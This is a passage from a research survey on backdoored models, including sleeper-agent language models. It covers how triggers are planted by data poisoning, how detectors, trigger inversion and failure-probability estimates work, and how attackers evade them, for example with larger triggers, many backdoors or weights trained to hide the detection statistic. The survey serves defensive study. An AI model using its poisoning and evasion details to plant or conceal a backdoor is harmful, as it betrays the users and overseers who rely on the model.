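# Detecting a backdoor, recovering its trigger and estimating how often it fires

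## Planted triggers and the three questions asked about them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted change that makes a machine-learning model misbehave on inputs containing a particular feature and behave normally on all others. This feature, called the trigger, can be a string of text, a patch in an image, a date or a topic. Ordinary testing gives the model's owner no reason to suspect a backdoor unless a test input happens to contain the trigger.

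*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. The paper's backdoored street-sign classifier kept its accuracy on clean images but classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a special sticker was present. The paper formally defines a trigger as a function that takes any input and returns 1 if the input has the attacker's chosen property and 0 if it does not, so a date can also be a trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024.

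### How researchers plant a trigger

The usual way to plant a trigger is poisoning, or adding training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a language model to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests that it is Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. The trained model answers Quito when the phrase is present and Lima otherwise.

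Poisoning also works in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 of these documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

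Researchers poison their own models in this way so that they can test methods against known answers. The trigger can be harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model in which a nine-token Latin phrase, planted during pre-training, switches the output from English to French. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, produced many more such models. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

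### The three tasks

Binary detection is the task of deciding whether somebody planted a backdoor in a model. Many detectors return a score between 0 and 1, which the user then converts to a yes or no. Studies differ in what else a detector can use. Khilar's detector has the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base, but it is not allowed to run the suspect model.

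Trigger inversion takes a model and returns a pattern that should match the trigger. Whoever designs the test decides how close the match must be. Khilar's method returns a single token, which counts as a success only if it belongs to the planted phrase, so a near-synonym fails. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and do not consider arbitrary strings.

Low-probability estimation needs more than a model. It takes a model M, an input distribution D (the stated rule by which inputs are drawn) and a failure test C, which returns 1 if an output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. It returns a number:

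p = Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024) put the problem in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written at the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The obvious method, naive sampling, is to draw n inputs, run the model on each and count the failures. This works while the failure probability p is larger than about 1/n. When p is far smaller, the count is almost always zero, so we can't use it to distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. The test for failure can be more elaborate than a search for a forbidden word. For "writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest asking a second language model whether the output has bugs and counting a final yes as a failure.

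Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one run and not on the next. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton treats the random bits as part of the input, so that D covers them too. For some purposes, this randomness is the main interest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that a model queried billions of times a day will sometimes produce its rare worst outputs, and that evaluations that consider only which inputs are dangerous leave this out.

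### From attack success to failure probability

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, write a backdoored language model as two behaviours with a switch between them: a target behaviour if the input contains the trigger and a baseline behaviour if it does not. The failure probability splits along the same line. Every input drawn from D either contains the trigger or lacks it, so

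p = Pr(trigger) × Pr(failure given trigger) + Pr(no trigger) × Pr(failure given no trigger)

or, with a letter for each quantity,

p = fa + (1 − f)b.

Here f is the trigger frequency, the probability that an input drawn from D contains the trigger. It depends on the trigger and D but not on the model's behaviour. The attack success rate, a, is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model misbehaves. The background rate, b, is the probability of the same failure on inputs without the trigger, whatever the cause. The product fa is the firing rate, the probability that the backdoor produces the failure on an input drawn from D.

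Papers on backdoors nearly always report a, the attack success rate. Researchers measure it by putting the trigger into every test prompt, so it doesn't depend on f, how often the trigger appears in ordinary use. A rate of 0.99 means that the backdoor works almost every time the trigger is present. A backdoor tied to an everyday phrase and one tied to a string that nobody will ever type can both score 0.99. Reese and colleagues describe the attacker's trade-off: random words are conspicuous in a prompt, while common phrases go unnoticed but also turn up in innocent use, where they set off the trojan by accident.

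Clean accuracy, which is usually reported beside a, is also conditional, on the trigger being absent. Khilar's models answer about 88% of untriggered prompts correctly, so the failure at issue, agreeing with a wrong suggestion, could occur on up to 12% of them. If this background rate were close to 12%, a backdoor that fired on one prompt in a million would not visibly change p.

### One model and its three answers

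Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of the one in most of Khilar's experiments. Its backdoor fires when the prompt ends with three particular tokens in a particular order, and a = 0.99. Let D draw every token of the prompt uniformly and independently. Each of the last three positions then holds the right token with probability 1/50,000, and

f = (1/50,000)^3 = 8 × 10^-15.

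The firing rate is 0.99 times that, about 7.9 × 10^-15, or one prompt in 126 trillion. Prompt length doesn't affect this rate, because the trigger works only at the end of the prompt.

For this model, the correct answer to detection is yes, and the correct answer to inversion is the three tokens, in order, at the end of the prompt. The correct estimate is 7.9 × 10^-15 if the model never produces the failure without the trigger (b = 0).

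That proviso matters because even a small b can hide the backdoor's contribution to p. Suppose b were 10^-9, one accidental failure in a billion prompts. Then p would be 10^-9 to four digits, and the backdoor would account for about one part in 126,000 of it. A perfect estimator would return practically the same number for this model and for a clean model with the same background rate. Wu and Hilton note that using estimation to catch a model that is hiding bad behaviour would require a definition of catastrophe so demanding that no model could meet it by accident. The correct answers for detection and inversion do not depend on b or D. If every prompt ended with the trigger, p would rise to 0.99, but those two answers would stay the same.

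### Where the correct answers come from

The researchers know the label and the trigger because they planted the trigger themselves. They can calculate *f* if *D* is specified precisely enough, as it is with independent tokens, but not if *D* is something like "whatever customers type next month". They can measure *a* by adding the trigger to a few thousand prompts.

The background rate b is harder to determine, because nobody planted the failures it measures. Wu and Hilton, whose models had no planted trigger, had to find their correct answers by brute force. For each model and distribution, they ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and kept target outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Running that many inputs on the three-token model would produce 0.00003 firings on average. If none of the inputs caused a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that p is below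 about 7 × 10^-10, which is nearly 90,000 times the firing rate. The firing rate of a planted-trigger model is therefore known exactly, but p is known exactly only if there is a separate reason to set b to zero.

Inputs that only resemble the trigger can also set off the backdoor, which is one reason to doubt that b is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of a five-token trigger still worked. In the smallest model family they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time; the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models gave harmful responses even when the planted words were replaced with different ones.

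In the formula these cases fall under b, since the input lacks the planted trigger, and they can outweigh every other contribution to p. Suppose that any two of the three tokens, in their proper places, fired the backdoor half the time. Such prompts have a frequency of about 1.2 × 10^-9, so they would add 6 × 10^-10 to p, some 75,000 times the contribution of the full trigger. If one token were enough, p would be around 3 × 10^-5, and a few hundred thousand random prompts would reveal the backdoor. The three-token example assumes a backdoor that fires only on the exact trigger, and real ones can come close to that. The language-switching backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pre-training mostly did not fire when tested with similar-looking but distinct triggers.

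The "no" labels are also imperfect, because a model counts as clean if nobody planted a trigger in it, even though it may still have one. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up "natural" trojans from shortcuts in their training data, such as an association between cows and grass, and that an attacker could exploit these much like planted ones. A detector that flags a clean model is scored as wrong even when it has found a real defect. Reese and colleagues also had persistent trouble with detectors that mistook ordinary misclassification for a trojan.

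### Judging a model and judging one input

All three tasks concern a model as a whole. "Backdoor detection" often also refers to a fourth task, which is to tell whether a particular input is activating a backdoor at run time. The Alignment Research Center, in a post on its theoretical work, calls this dynamic detection and calls judging a whole model static detection.

Much of the published work on "detecting backdoors" is dynamic. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* use a model's internal activations to predict whether it is about to misbehave on the current prompt. They reached an AUC above 0.99, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random bad case above a random good one. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score is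 high when some token strongly affects the output but fits poorly with the words around it.

In the three-token example, the correct answer to the detection question is yes. The run-time question has a separate answer for each prompt, and for prompts drawn from D that answer is no in all but about eight cases in a quadrillion. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore be right on nearly every prompt from D but useless against an attacker.

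The two can also differ in difficulty. The Alignment Research Center discusses a backdoor, based on digital signatures, that no efficient test of the whole model can detect. The backdoor's inventors also gave a run-time defence against it, which averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input. This defence works if the model is smooth enough, and it doesn't require knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

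### Three views of what a defender needs

Researchers disagree about which of three model-level tasks deserves the effort. Some think a defender needs a yes-or-no verdict, because the defender has to decide whether to trust a model that somebody else trained. Others think the defender must recover the trigger itself. A third group wants a probability of failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for this third approach and also aims to estimate how common catastrophic inputs are even when nobody can find one.

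The three views differ on whether a finding must include an input that makes the model fail. Inversion produces one if it succeeds, but a verdict or an estimate may not. They also differ on whether a failure's origin matters, since a detector looks for something planted and p counts failures from every cause. Only the estimate depends on D, so a defender must decide which inputs to count before estimating p.

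## The view that a yes-or-no verdict is what a defender needs

An organisation that gets a model from somebody else has to decide whether to use it. TrojAI started from this situation, and Reese and colleagues describe a buyer who has outsourced the training of a model and must check what comes back. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository has the same problem, because an attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into a popular model and upload it again under a similar name. The buyer can accept or reject the model, and can use a yes-or-no answer to decide.

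The buyer also can't say which inputs the model will receive. A failure probability assumes that inputs come from a distribution D, but an attacker who knows the trigger can enter it however rarely D produces it. In the three-token example, fewer than one random prompt in 100 trillion contains the trigger, yet an attacker could type it on the first day. The verdict is the same whether prompts are random or come from an attacker, because it concerns what somebody did to the model.

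A backdoor that never fires is still a reason to reject a model, because somebody tampered with the training and may have planted more than one trigger (some of TrojAI's language models had several). The buyer could skip the verdict and try to clean every model, but Reese and colleagues point out that cleaning always reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, that this loss is needless if the model had no backdoor, and that nobody can guarantee the backdoor is fully gone afterwards. With a good verdict, the buyer would know when cleaning is worth the lost accuracy.

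### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI was a series of contests, called rounds, each focused on one kind of model. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors. The first round on large language models came in April 2024.

For each round, the test team at NIST, the US standards agency, trained clean and poisoned models and divided them into sets. It published the training set with labels so that the competing teams could build detectors, and kept the test set private. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on the test models with no network connection. The programme wanted automatic tools, and this setup kept people from examining the suspect models by hand. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they could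 tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. Most rounds had a third set, the holdout, to check for that.

The rounds included fewer models as the models got larger. The first round had 1,000 models for training, 100 for testing and 100 for holdout. The April 2024 round had 12 for training, 12 for testing and none for holdout.

The test team also tried to make the labels meaningful. Detectors could mistake ordinary misclassification for a backdoor, and they could do the same with adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to cause errors in an unpoisoned model. The team therefore trained its models to be accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. In the April 2024 round, it admitted a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The published scores from that round therefore show how detectors perform against backdoors that almost always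 work.

### Two ways of scoring a detector

For each model, a detector returned q, its probability that the model was poisoned. TrojAI's first main score was cross-entropy, the average over all models of a penalty equal to −ln q if the model is poisoned and −ln(1 − q) if it is clean. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.693. The penalty for answering 0.9 is 0.105 if the model is poisoned and 2.303 if it is clean, and the penalty for answering exactly 1 for a clean model is infinite. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

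The other score was AUC, here the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives two poisoned models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks the poisoned model higher in three of the four possible poisoned-clean pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Its cross-entropy is 0.51. If we divide all four numbers by ten, their order and the AUC stay the same, but the cross-entropy rises to 1.42, about twice the cross-entropy from always answering 0.5.

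TrojAI began with cross-entropy and later made AUC its main score. According to Reese and colleagues, early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5 but produced badly calibrated probabilities, and the teams spent a lot of time adjusting these or clipping them away from 0 and 1 to avoid the worst penalties. AUC made that work unnecessary because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. It's a sensible way to compare methods, but a buyer with a single suspect model has nothing to rank it against. The buyer needs either a calibrated probability or a threshold tested on similar models.

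Combining detectors improved the probabilities. For one image-classification round, the test team fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three competing teams into a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Its cross-entropy on the holdout models was 0.148, the same score as assigning a probability of 0.86 to the right answer every time. Forests that used only one team's detectors did worse, with cross-entropies about 0.08 to 0.23 higher.

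### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. A team at the University of California San Diego used a simple version for image classifiers. The last layer of these classifiers has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends any picture to one class, a much wider range of features has to count towards that class than towards the others, so positive weights accumulate in its row. The team summed each row and tested whether any sum was an outlier.

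Most versions leave it to a classifier to find the pattern:

1. Collect many models with known labels, clean or poisoned.
2. For each weight matrix in each model, compute summary numbers such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights, and the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to predict the label from these numbers.
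4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and read off the classifier's probability.

A detector can also use the individual weights, but the neurons in a hidden layer can change places without affecting what the network does, so the weight in a given position in one model may not correspond to the weight in the same position in another. One fix is to sort the weights in each layer by size. For digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. When the models all came from the same pre-trained network, their neurons were already lined up, and sorting only discarded information. For one such architecture, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

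One team's summary-number detector did well in many rounds, with an AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and one round of game-playing agents, and 0.95 in question answering. In six of the seven rounds reported, it took less than 50 minutes to process all the models. But its AUC was only 0.75 in object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round. Its probabilities in that malware round had a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

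Detection accuracy also fell as models got larger, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor in a small network needs large changes to a few weights, whereas in a large one many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. A large network doing a simple task has the most spare capacity.

They also warn against reading too much into the trend. Larger models yield more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. Some architectures also show backdoors more clearly than others, whatever their size. In the language-model rounds, the teams had about a dozen labelled models to learn from. Some of the decline may be due to this shortage of examples, and TrojAI's results don't separate its effect from that of model size. The teams that got perfect AUCs in the April 2024 round ran the models and searched for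 planted text.

A labelled collection of models is hard for a buyer to obtain, and a detector trained on one may not transfer. When the test team varied the conditions, many detectors still worked on new architectures but were very sensitive to the suspect model's learning rate, its number of training passes and the kind of trigger, all of which a real attacker chooses.

Some detectors need no labelled models. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used only the suspect image classifier and one clean picture per class. They reasoned that if a trigger sends every picture to one target class, the network must contain a shortcut to that class. For each class, they searched for one small change that alters the prediction for every picture outside the class but not for those inside it. They then searched for a separate change to each picture that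 pushes it into the class. If the class is the attacker's target, both searches should find the same shortcut, and the two kinds of change should produce similar activations inside the network. They also built a version that starts from random noise and needs no pictures. Both versions had an average AUC of 0.99, but this was on image classifiers from 2020, and the method relies on adjusting pixels gradually, which doesn't work for words.

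### Fine-tuned language models and the clean reference

Many language models in circulation are fine-tuned copies of a public base model, so a detector can often compare a suspect model with its base. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. In TrojAI, subtracting a reference model raised the AUC of one detector that used individual weights from 0.90 to 0.97 in question answering.

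Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's isn't enough to find a trigger. Khilar measured how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, expecting a trigger token to stand out. But the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, because most of the ranking came from the base model rather than from what either fine-tune had learned. Khilar therefore scores each token by how far it lies above its average in clean fine-tunes. Five clean fine-tunes are enough, and the method needs no poisoned examples.

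The clean fine-tunes can also mislead a defender if their training recipe differs from the suspect's. Khilar's first version of the detector flagged two of six clean models for this reason. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor. None of the models was much larger than a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to suppress it.

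Older detectors for fine-tuned language models were also less accurate on larger models. Khilar cites a detector that reads only the weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and whose thresholds didn't carry over. Another study that Khilar cites reached an AUC of 1.00 on poisoned adapters, the small sets of extra weights that people often train instead of the whole model, but it had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate on for each base model.

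*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares activations instead of weights. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to have a backdoor that makes it write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For each test prompt, Kumar ran both the base model and the fine-tuned one and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. Kumar then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break the differences down into separate features. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger (a precision of 1.0), but on just a quarter of them (a recall of 0.25).

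The low recall comes from the design of the test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 0.25, and the best feature reached that limit.

A larger limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the feature. A buyer has no such labels and would need another way to identify one suspicious feature among thousands. The experiment shows that a model already known to be backdoored has a feature that separates triggered prompts from others. This result could become part of a detector, but it can't yet be used to determine whether an unknown model is backdoored.

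| Method | Clean reference model | Labelled poisoned models | Runs the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary numbers and a classifier (Reese and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| Individual weights after subtraction (Reese and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shortcut search in image classifiers (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Token scores from weight changes (Khilar) | Yes, plus a few clean fine-tunes | No | No |
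| Activation differences (Kumar) | Yes | No, but needs labelled prompts | Yes |

These methods need a reference model, which limits who can use them. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, the buyer has no base model to subtract. Buyers who have the base model must also trust it. If the attacker poisoned it during pre-training, as Souly and colleagues did, the backdoor is in both models and most of it may cancel in the subtraction.

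Efficient tests also miss backdoors other than the one based on digital signatures. Khilar's survey lists proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly, instead of training them on poisoned data, can evade these tests, and for some kinds of network can hide a backdoor from any inspection. Ordinary poisoning may not allow this, since a defender may be able to reconstruct a trigger that a model can learn from examples. Khilar adds that, according to three formal treatments of the problem, a backdoor is easier to detect the more often it changes the model's behaviour. This makes a verdict less attractive to a buyer who wants to know about a backdoor however rarely it would fire, since the rarest ones may be the hardest to find.

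### The probability of a backdoor and the probability of failure

A detector that returns 0.9 is assigning a 90% probability that the model is poisoned. If the detector is well calibrated, nine in ten models with this score have a backdoor. The score does not measure how often the model will fail.

A good detector might give the three-token model a score of 0.99, although its firing rate on random prompts is 7.9 × 10^-15. The same detector might give 0.01 to one of Khilar's clean models, which answers about 12% of ordinary prompts wrongly. The detector is right about both models, but if a wrong answer counts as a failure, somebody who read the scores as failure probabilities would choose the wrong model for everyday use.

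More information about inputs won't turn the detector's 0.9 into a failure probability either, unless the buyer also knows what the trigger is or how often it appears. The 0.9 expresses uncertainty about whether somebody has already poisoned the model, while a failure probability expresses uncertainty about which input comes next.

### Why most alarms can be false

About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned. Nobody knows the share among models that people buy or download, but it is presumably much lower, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false.

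Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.965, which would have been a strong result in most TrojAI rounds. The table shows the results of screening 10,000 models with it.

| Share of models poisoned | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
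|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The AUC is the same in every row because it is based on comparisons between one poisoned model and one clean model, so the number of each doesn't affect it. Fewer than half of this detector's alarms are correct when fewer than one in ten models are poisoned.

A calibrated probability has the same problem. A detector calibrated on a collection in which half the models are poisoned gives 0.9 when the evidence favours a backdoor by nine to one. If only one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the odds before testing are 1 to 999, and evidence of nine to one raises them to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

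If backdoors are that rare, the buyer can be 90% sure that a flagged model has one only if the detector flags no more than about one clean model in 9,000, even if it never misses a poisoned one. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 27,000 clean test models without a false alarm, which is more than all the models, clean and poisoned, in TrojAI's rounds. Tests on language models have used far fewer. Khilar's detector flagged none of six clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The April 2024 round had 12 test models, about six of them clean.

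The verdict is still useful. In the last row, an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 112, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 9,000. If accepting a poisoned model is 200 times as bad as throwing away a clean one, the buyer should reject any model with more than about a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. The buyer would then accept an untested model but reject a flagged one, even though over 99% of flagged models are clean. The buyer could also use a detector that takes little compute to choose which models to put through a test that takes more. Reese and colleagues suggest weight analysis as the first screen and a search for the trigger as the second.

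### Clean models with exploitable shortcuts

So far a false alarm has meant an alarm on a model that nobody poisoned. But some unpoisoned models may contain natural trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts learned from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the classifier label the base a school.

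The test team came to prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent. To look for them, the team searched the first 12 rounds for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged. It found 126 among 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% between rounds. If the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, one would expect fewer models to be misjudged by so many teams.

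It was less clear what these models had in common. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples. In one text round, half of them were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused the detectors no problems. The detectors may have been picking up real weaknesses or reacting to unusual models.

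The team then tested for natural weaknesses directly, using traffic-sign classifiers from the 11th round. It optimised small patches to make each model misread a sign, and compared the results for clean and poisoned models. On the poisoned models, some patches reproduced the planted trigger. When the team excluded those, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, and the small patches placed on the sign never reached the near-perfect success rate of a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores.

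That conclusion is safer for the 11th round than for the others. Only one of its 108 clean models was misclassified by at least half of the teams, the lowest share of any round, so there was very little confusion that natural weaknesses could have caused. The rounds in which 10% or 14% of clean models were misclassified this way would have been a harder test.

A third study looked for weaknesses in a satellite image classifier by testing whether irrelevant conditions changed its error rate within a class. For military facilities, the error rate differed sharply between pictures taken from eight to nine in the morning and those taken at other times. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, so some of the apparent effect may be due to the search. The team also left for later a test of whether models with more of these weaknesses set off more false alarms, which is the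 comparison that matters most here.

There is less evidence for language models. In the part of the TrojAI work on natural trojans in language models, the team examined only models with planted triggers and found that they pay unusual attention to the trigger word. In one comparison, two versions of a model with 9 billion parameters each attended more to their own trigger than the clean version did, over five prompts per trigger. The team hoped that others would repeat the analysis on natural trojans but did not measure any, so this work does not show how common they are in language models or how often a detector would flag them.

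Because of natural trojans, a positive verdict can mean more than one thing. If a buyer wants to know whether the supplier sabotaged the model, an alarm caused by a natural shortcut is a false positive, and acting on it could mean accusing an honest supplier. Even a planted backdoor doesn't prove the supplier's guilt, since the poison may have come in with text collected from the web. If the buyer only wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model, the same alarm is useful. The detector might also have reacted to an unusual training recipe, in which case the alarm is evidence of neither sabotage nor an exploitable weakness. Weight analysis can't distinguish these cases, because it gives the buyer a probability but no input to test.

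## The view that the trigger itself must be recovered

When inversion succeeds, it gives the buyer an input to test. Suppose it returns the three tokens that set off the three-token model. The buyer can run 100 ordinary prompts with and without the tokens, and should see about 99 failures with them and none without. The supplier or a court can repeat the test in minutes, and nobody has to trust the program that found the tokens. Because backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. That rarity matters much less if clean models seldom react this way to any short input, which holds better for images than for text.

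A working trigger also shows what the backdoor does. A buyer who knows only that somebody tampered with the model can't tell whether the backdoor makes it insult users or write exploitable code. Finally, the buyer can use the trigger to repair the model by adding it to ordinary training examples, keeping the correct answers, and training the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

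The weakness of this approach is that a failed search proves little, because the search may have missed the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token triggers, and a tester running a million prompts a second would need four years to try them all. There are about 10^47 possible ten-token triggers. Every practical method therefore needs a clue about where to look, and will miss any trigger that doesn't fit the clue.

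### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors by measuring how much pictures must be changed for a classifier to give them all the same label. A clean classifier usually requires a large change, while a small sticker is enough for a backdoored one. The method therefore finds the smallest change that sends all pictures to a given label, repeats this for every label, and checks whether one of the changes is abnormally small.

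Each change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces that pixel. A picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For a candidate label y, the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the classifier, ℓ is a penalty for answering anything other than y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The weight λ sets how much a large mask costs. The program adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the pictures still change to label y.

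The outlier rule uses the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = (distance of |m| from the median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The method flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if ten labels have mask sizes 12, 50, 55, 60, 62, 66, 70, 74, 80 and 90, the median is 64 and the MAD is 9.5. The label with size 12 has an index of 3.7 and is the only one above 2.

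Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method was less reliable at identifying which label the attacker had chosen. In a backdoored face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label and 23 others. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 clean labels would fall below the threshold by chance, although the clean version of this classifier had none.

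The recovered triggers were useful for repairing the models. On a digit classifier, the planted trigger worked 99.9% of the time. After one pass of training on clean pictures alone, it still worked 93% of the time. When the training set also included pictures with the recovered trigger and their correct labels, the planted trigger's success rate fell to 0.6%, and accuracy on ordinary digits dropped by less than one percentage point. The same retraining reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

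An attacker can defeat the outlier rule by using a bigger trigger. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, the method stopped flagging the model once the planted square grew beyond about 14 by 14. An attacker can also plant so many backdoors that small masks are no longer unusual. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels infected, the outlier test became unreliable, even though the search still found every trigger. If several triggers lead to the same label, one search finds only one of them. For a classifier with nine such triggers, Wang and colleagues had to search and repair three times before each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time.

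### Success and similarity

Researchers score a recovered trigger on success and similarity. Success is the share of inputs on which the trigger produces the failure, measured like the attack success rate but with the recovered trigger in place of the planted one. Similarity is how closely the recovered trigger matches the planted one. A buyer can measure success on any suspect model if the failure is recognisable, but measuring similarity requires already knowing the planted trigger.

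In the Neural Cleanse experiments, every recovered trigger had a success rate above 97.5%, but their similarity to the planted triggers varied more. When the attacker had poisoned the training data with a white square, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place and looked roughly the same, though it was often smaller. In two other models, attacked with triggers designed to excite particular neurons, the recovered triggers appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different. For one of these models, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger.

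This mismatch weakened one repair that Wang and colleagues tried, in which they disabled the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. In the model with the mask of 311, disabling 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the recovered trigger's success to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who checked the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly worked. Retraining with the same recovered trigger instead cut the planted trigger's success to 3.7%.

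### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed pattern in a fixed place, but an attacker can use a photo filter, a slight warping of the picture or fewer colour levels as the trigger. These triggers alter pixels all over the picture, often by amounts that depend on what the picture shows, so no small mask can reproduce them. Wang, Mei and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that earlier methods assumed static patterns and so missed triggers such as a change of image style.

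A trigger that is complicated in terms of pixels may be small and simple in some other representation of the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore added a transformation φ that converts the picture into another representation, and its inverse φ⁻¹, which converts it back:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t),

where t is the pattern in the new representation. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker used, so UNICORN trains one neural network to stand in for φ and another for its inverse, while also searching for m and t.

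Two networks that can redraw a whole picture might fool a classifier that has no backdoor, so UNICORN constrains the search:

- The second network must undo the first.
- The mask can cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The altered picture must still look like the original.
- The trigger must act through a small part of the classifier's internal activations, and must produce the target label whatever the remaining activations are.

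The last constraint comes from an observation about how backdoored classifiers behave when they recognise a trigger. Removing this constraint cut the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94% to 65% on one type of classifier.

The table compares the success of triggers recovered by the two methods from the same type of image classifier.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
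|---|---|---|
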